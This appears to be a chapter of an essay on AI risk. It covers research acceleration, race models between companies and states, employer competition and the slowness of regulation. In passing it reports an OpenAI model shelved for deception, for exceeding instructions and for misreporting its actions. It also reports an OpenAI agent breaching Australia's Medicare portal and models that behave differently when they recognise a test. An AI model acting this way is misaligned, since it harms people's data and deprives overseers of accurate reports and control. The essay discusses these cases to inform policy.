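In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its next generation. From mid-August to late October, evaluators from METR were at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

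The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), partly supports him. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

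METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is less certain. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power speeds it up by 100%. But Tadepalli assumes that a company will buy more computing power when AI makes its researchers more productive. If so, AI is indirectly responsible for some of the speed-up attributed to computing power.

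AI progress also speeds up less than engineering does. An earlier 2026 estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the engineering speed-up at 1.6 times and the overall speed-up at 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need computing power.

People still choose the problems, too. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest expected scores in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had picked the question and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable.

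Whether such a loop would accelerate depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this with a parameter, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time the previous one took. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long.

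Estimates of r may be too high because some new methods help mainly in very large training runs. A company that keeps enlarging its runs may credit these methods with gains it wouldn't see if its stock of chips were fixed. In Davidson's made-up example, correcting for this cuts an efficiency gain from roughly threefold to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the real correction is probably small too, and asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

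### Does adoption set the pace?

The strongest objection to this argument comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption, rather than capability, sets the pace of AI's effects on society. Developers must first turn a new method into useful products, and organisations must then rearrange their work around them. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because owners had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, institutions may have decades to adapt even if models improve every month.

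Figures from 2026 largely support them on ordinary work. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

Even heavy use of AI may change less than it seems to. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Somebody still has to review the code, decide what to release and find people who want it.

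Adoption is much faster, however, in industries close to the technology. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. A national average is therefore a poor guide to adoption at companies where AI helps to build AI.

Slow adoption delays job loss. A model that could do half of a country's office work displaces nobody until employers use it. But adoption could speed up, because a new company that starts out with AI agents has no old departments to reorganise. Employers can also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve.

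Slow adoption restrains security threats much less. Criminals can try a new tool without anyone's approval, and their victims don't need to be using AI. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of these breaches to suspected AI use.

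Epoch AI's polls in June and September found no increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents. However, the September poll could have caught only the start of the rise, and many attacks hit organisations whose customers may not notice for months. The British agency also thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Slow adoption can therefore make this risk worse, because defenders are often slow to adopt. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber skills by six to seven months. Defenders with access to the closed models have roughly that long to prepare.

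In an arms race, slow adoption of AI delays the weapons more than it delays the rivalry. An army may need years to buy drones and train operators, but a government can react at once to what it expects a rival's AI to do. Codebreaking doesn't need wide adoption either, since one small team with a strong enough model could do a great deal of it.

Whether slow adoption limits power concentration depends on where the power comes from. It limits what an AI company earns from selling models, but not the advantage of knowing about weaknesses that nobody else has found. Slow adoption may even help the few organisations that adopt early. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and such a company would gain most while its rivals still needed 1,000 people for the same work.

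Slow adoption mainly limits the gradual form of loss of control, since a hospital or ministry can't hand decisions to software it hasn't adopted. A sudden loss of control could begin inside an AI company, before the model has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and a very capable agent with few permissions may do little harm. But inside the company, managers set those permissions, however slowly everyone else adopts AI.

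## How does competition feed them?

Managers consider their rivals when they decide how long to test a model. A company that spends three extra months on testing loses sales and perhaps its lead. If the testing prevents a disaster, everyone is safer, including the rivals that didn't wait.

Economists call this a collective-action problem. Suppose three companies are developing similar models. If one delays for a month to do extra testing, it loses $100 million in profit but prevents $240 million of expected damage, which would fall equally on all three. A company that delays alone loses $100 million to spare itself $80 million of damage, so none of them delays. If all three delayed, each would still lose $100 million but would avoid $240 million of damage. All three would gain from a rule that bound everyone, but each would gain more by breaking it while the others kept it. The example leaves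 out any damage to people outside the companies.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

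A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know these numbers. If both choose total safety, they score 0.5 and 0.2, and the leader wins without any danger. But the second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two teams would keep cutting in turn.

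The cuts stop when the second team no longer gains by overtaking the leader. If the leader's safety is s and the capability gap is 0.3, the second team must lower its safety to s − 0.3 to overtake, so winning is worth s − 0.3 to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity. The two are equal when s = 0.3/e. In general, the leader's safety settles at the capability gap divided by the enmity, or at 1 if that figure is higher than 1. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

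Such a race can leave both teams worse off. When enmity is 0.5, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the second team. If both had stuck to total safety, the same team would have won, and the result would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the second team.

Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

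| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the danger. The effect of extra teams is easiest to follow when the teams have no information and enmity is 1. Giving up 0.1 of safety raises a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, however many rivals it has. With one rival, the team would have won half the time, and each of those wins carries an extra 10% risk of disaster, so the gain and the loss cancel out. With four rivals, it would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from the added risk and cuts safety.

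Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can do harm. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety may decide the race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. In that case, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

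Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Mergers would leave fewer companies in control of the technology, which may outweigh the benefit for anyone who also worries about power concentration.

### Luck, laggards and second chances

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and measure decisiveness with a parameter, m. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, and 95% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

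Luck also changes how information affects the danger. Two states that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Their example of the first effect is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the US built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the US had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. Sputnik is an example of the second effect. In 1957 the US learned from the launch of this first satellite that it was behind but close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift.

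In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find an exception when two states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable. The state that is behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, so the shared danger falls if it catches up. The paper also finds that safety research can partly offset its own benefits. For example, a government that learns how to halve a drone's chance of attacking the wrong target may field the drone a year earlier.

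People seem to respond to rivals in this way, though the evidence is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

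The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. When they searched the data afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The first pattern was robust, but the second was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company may put everyone at risk.

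Companies can change course as they watch each other, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The distance between capability and safety resembles the capability-control gap, except that Fudenberg and Koh assume both can be measured in the same unit.

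If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader goes only a chosen distance ahead of safety before waiting for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the firms' expectations of each other matter a great deal. These results hold even if each firm cares only about its own profit.

Information about rivals also has a different effect in the two models. In the 2013 model, a team that learns about its rival can only adjust how much safety it gives up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond if a rival stops waiting, which gives each firm a reason to keep waiting. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a time, because it can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Which model fits better depends on whether AI companies are in one final race or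 expect to keep watching each other for years.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

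The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts how strongly the commercial prize rewards speed until the companies in the model race that fast. The model is more useful for separating two motives for racing. Each company wants to arrive first, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common pace, or 69% if the starting danger is 25% instead of 75%. The contest's share is smaller if Gan removes the other motive first, so the split between the two is less certain than it appears from these figures.

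When just one of Gan's companies slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. That is a reason for companies to slow down together, as Amodei proposes in his September plan.

### Developers, states and employers

Developers under pressure can save time by cutting tests, monitoring and security work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

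Outsiders rarely see which tests a company has skipped, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies, citing concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). That year OpenAI also disbanded a team that worked on controlling future AI systems. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but broke that promise, according to a report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The researchers' complaints are more direct evidence of competition's effect than the broken promise, since a company without rivals might also prefer to use its computing power for products.

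Competition between developers contributes most directly to security threats and loss of control, because it leads them to rush testing. It also brings job loss forward by getting better models to employers sooner. It could either limit or increase power concentration. While competition lasts, it prevents any one company from dominating, but a company that won decisively might have nobody left to check it.

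States compete for safety from each other as well as for money, so enmity between them can be much higher. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that actors who see second place as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical parallel from the Second World War, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and others stayed worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. This uncertainty explains the project's haste better than it explains the test itself, which took place two months after Germany surrendered.

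Competition between states causes the arms race risk, and it can lead to war before anyone has built the decisive system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government has reason to attack first if it believes AI will soon let an enemy dominate it. AI that could find missiles and nuclear submarines would add to the danger, because a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has to react quickly to ambiguous warnings. This rivalry also feeds loss of control, as with the hurried drone swarms, and security threats when governments stockpile new means of attack. If one state won outright, it would also concentrate power.

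Competition also affects employers that don't build AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose AI can do a $100,000 job for $30,000, so an employer saves $70,000 by replacing the worker. The worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35,000 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3,500 of this, and the other nine lose the rest.

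In the model, each further job is harder to automate than the last, so a firm eventually stops. A firm that counts only $3,500 of lost sales automates more jobs before stopping than one that counted all $35,000. With these numbers, the ten firms automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. A monopolist would count the whole loss, so more competition makes the excess worse. Each firm profits from cutting jobs whatever its rivals choose, so it isn't imitating them. Imitation is a closer description of an extension of the model where AI also raises output. Each firm then automates to win customers from the others, but because they all do it, no firm's market share changes.

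The result depends on displaced workers staying poorer for some time and on owners not spending the savings on the same products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. This doesn't show that rivalry caused the cuts.

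Competition between employers mainly feeds job loss, but it can also lead to gradual loss of control. A manager who wants a person to check every decision may stop requiring it once a competitor shows that customers will accept cheaper, unchecked work.

### OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026

Recent conduct offers mixed evidence for this account. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A new frontier model every month or two is what one would expect from a company with a close rival.

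But OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra in August, perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

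Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). By shelving it, OpenAI gave up an October launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

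A simple race model doesn't predict this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a close rival cuts its precautions, so it wouldn't discard a finished product. The most likely explanation is that much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself, because businesses don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Preventing faults like these is also in the developer's commercial interest, so the collective-action problem is weaker than it would be for a model that behaved well but helped strangers build weapons.

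A company also loses less by giving up a release than by giving up research. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it could keep developing a replacement. The August pause in training is a better counterexample because it held back development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees a high enough shared danger will wait out of self-interest, which offers another explanation for the pause. The pause came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, which may well have changed OpenAI's view of the danger. OpenAI has since backed international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, as one would expect of a company that is willing to wait but would prefer that others wait too.

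These decisions show that competitive pressure doesn't always override caution, but they don't show that the pressure is weak. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders can't see how many other models passed narrowly, or what OpenAI's managers would have decided if Anthropic had been about to release something better.

### Can companies compete on safety?

Amodei hoped that Anthropic could make rivalry improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so its rivals have to match its precautions. Carmakers do something similar when they advertise crash-test results.

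Competition rewards safety only when customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one and are harmed themselves if they choose badly. Both conditions held fairly well for GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. They hold much less well for a flaw that helps attackers harm other people, or for risks that arise inside a company before it sells anything. Outside evaluators can help customers judge safety, but they can't make customers pay to protect other people.

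By September, Amodei no longer thought such a race was enough. He also wanted companies to agree on common limits, with some support from government.

### Does the winner take all?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the idea that a state should want to race in the first place. Their target is the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people in every kind of mental work, before its rivals do. Supporters of this view expect AGI to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough power to dominate the whole world. They see the choice roughly like this, with country A's payoff first in each pair:

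| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A is better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue first that the 2 is too high. A race makes several catastrophes more likely, including war, misuse and AI that resists control, and solving the technical problem of alignment would prevent only the last. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need better models, both to study and to use as assistants. That may be true of technical research, but better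 models won't do much to speed up treaties or laws.

They therefore lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This change alone doesn't remove the dilemma, because if B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint becomes much stronger if a mutual race is worse than domination by the rival, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise but set aside.

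Their doubts about the winner's prize matter more. A country with AGI might easily dominate one that had only today's AI, but not one that was a few months behind. To win outright, it would need a long lead, and long leads are hard to keep. Followers can copy or steal what the leader has built, and a desperate rival might sabotage its data centres. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each country now prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Assurances, inspections and threats of retaliation can reduce that fear, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each country would do better to race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

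The argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is a key uncertainty. Their reply also covers only part of the problem, because companies will compete for customers and employers will compete to cut costs even if nobody can dominate the world.

### Is there a race between the US and China?

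Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, argues that the race between the United States and China is partly rhetoric. Talk of a race is common in Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and that a congressional commission on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. But when they wrote in 2025, they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun.

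Some of those who talk about a race also gain from such talk. OpenAI has opposed certain rules, such as limits on training with copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. A company that wants fewer rules has a reason to describe its foreign rivals as ruthless and close behind.

Whether a race is real or imagined may matter less than it first appears. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US to look into an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it had he known that the Germans would fail. The American programme went ahead even though the German one was far behind. Talk of a race can also create one. In an earlier paper, which Fernández Domingos and Han cite, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race could undermine cooperation on responsible AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such talk may raise the enmity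 between two countries without changing either's capability, and that alone is enough to make both cut their precautions.

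## Why do institutions lag behind, and what does the lag allow?

A rule that bound every AI company would remove much of the reason to rush. Parliaments, regulators, courts and treaty bodies have to write such a rule, check whether companies obey it and punish those that don't. While these institutions lag behind the technology, companies largely decide for themselves how much danger everyone else should bear.

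### Four kinds of weakness

An institution may fall short in speed, knowledge, authority or independence. A restaurant inspector who visits once in five years is too slow. One who can't tell spoiled meat from safe meat lacks knowledge, and one who can tell but can't close the kitchen lacks authority. An inspector whose wages come from the restaurant lacks independence, however quick and expert she is. Fixing one weakness may leave the others untouched. For example, a government can hire engineers who understand AI, but that won't give them the power to stop a release.

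Each of the five risks has institutions that would normally contain it. For each risk, the last column of the table gives what seems to be the biggest gap in those institutions, though this is a matter of judgement.

| Risk | Institutions that normally contain it | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Tax and welfare systems | Speed |
| Power concentration | Courts, elections and competition authorities | Independence |
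| Security threats | Security agencies | Knowledge |
| Arms races | Treaties | Authority |
| Loss of control | Safety regulators | Knowledge and authority |

Most rich countries can already tax profits and support people who are out of work, but their tax and benefit systems adjust slowly. Suppose AI replaces a million workers who earned $50,000 each, in a country that taxes wages at 30% and pays unemployed people $20,000 a year. The government loses $15 billion in tax and pays out $20 billion in benefits. If the AI costs employers 30% of the old wages, they save $35 billion, and a 20% tax on profits recovers $7 billion of that. The government is $28 billion a year worse off until parliament changes the taxes or the workers find new jobs.

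Courts and voters can check powerful people only if those people don't control them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability. Courts can also be slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and changed the search market.

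Security agencies have strong legal powers and can act fast, but private companies hold much of the information they need. US officials learned of the weaknesses in internet cryptography from Anthropic and OpenAI.

No authority stands above the states that sign treaties, so a government can refuse to join and may be able to leave later. Chatham House (2026) finds that most efforts to govern AI stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to limit frontier capabilities or military use.

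An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that looks unsafe, but few countries have a comparable power over AI. The UN panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". A regulator with that power would still need to know which systems are unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

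### Acting early or acting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with any new technology. At first, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was dust from untarred roads. When smog and traffic deaths became obvious, whole cities already depended on cars.

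Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm. The UN panel warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. Collingridge's dilemma depends on a technology becoming hard to change, but the evidence dilemma could arise even if the technology stayed easy to change, if the harm came before the studies did.

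The two reports aren't fully independent of each other, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. But the panel has 40 members, including scientists from the United States, China and Russia. The United Nations (2026) says they serve independently of any government or company.

A made-up example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a new kind of AI agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage unless somebody intervenes. A rule introduced now costs $10 billion and prevents only 80% of the damage, because officials know so little. The expected cost of acting now is $10 billion + 20% × $20 billion, or $14 billion.

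If officials wait a year, they will know whether the agent is dangerous. They can then spend the $10 billion only if it is, on a better rule that stops all further damage. If a dangerous agent would cause $30 billion of damage during that year, the expected cost of waiting is 20% × ($30 billion + $10 billion), or $8 billion, so waiting is better. If it would cause $90 billion of damage, the expected cost of waiting is $20 billion, so acting now is better. The two choices have the same expected cost when the damage would be $60 billion.

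Officials rarely know any of these numbers, but the example fits Kolt and colleagues' advice to act early on harms that spread fast. But if officials can't repeal a bad rule, one against a harmless agent will keep costing money for years, which is the danger of acting early that Bengio and colleagues describe. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are cheap to correct.

Governments find it easier to agree on harms they can already see. The G7's 2026 commitments included coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The AI discussions also covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

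Some governments also find it harder than others to gather evidence. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. A health ministry outside these two countries may depend on a model it can't inspect and have to take the developer's word that the model is safe.

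### How ready are 24 countries?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators in six groups: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The assessors gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, using public information up to August 31, 2026. Either of the top two grades means a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

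| Selected indicators | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About one-third |
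| Data, supply-chain and open-source governance | Fewer than 30% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

Governments have made more progress in writing standards and watching for problems than in stopping them. About 16 of the 24 governments have stable ways to monitor risks, but only about five have stable controls on what a system may do once it is in use.

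The assessment relies on public information, so it may give credit for good rules that nobody enforces and miss the secret abilities of security agencies. It excludes military AI, so it provides little evidence about arms races. Only three of the countries are in the two lower income groups, which is too few for firm conclusions about poorer countries.

The assessment comes from the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes the conference as organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, co-leads the programme behind the assessment with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts much of the talk about a race between the US and China. Alibaba Cloud,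 Baidu and Huawei contributed, as did the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a European safety group. Some of the contributors therefore build the systems that governments are supposed to control. But the assessment doesn't rank countries, and its least flattering finding, that few governments can control deployment, doesn't obviously serve the companies or the Chinese state.

### The Medicare breach

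In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay could have mattered far more than the breach. If the agent had exposed patients' records, criminals might have had months to use them before anyone warned the patients. The government also couldn't tell other agencies to check their own systems for the same weakness. It mainly lacked knowledge, and the company best placed to supply it was in another country.

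Some places have rules on reporting, but these don't apply across borders. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to a Californian office, and the law's definition of such incidents is aimed at much graver events than this one. OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but most of them dated from May or June.

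### Licensing without a licensing law

Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

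Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the administration is, in practice, licensing AI models. An ordinary licensing law would specify who needs a licence, which tests a model has to pass, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

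The Commerce Department used an existing law to take two frontier models off the market, which suggests that a lack of authority is not the only problem with institutions. But if officials keep the criteria to themselves, a developer can't know which standards its next model has to meet, and the public can't check whether officials go easier on a company they like. A regulator that has the authority to act quickly but isn't independent may reduce a security threat while concentrating more power in the government.

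### What do existing rules bind?

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a government binding AI companies by law. It places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and since August 2025 it has also covered general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little about arms races.

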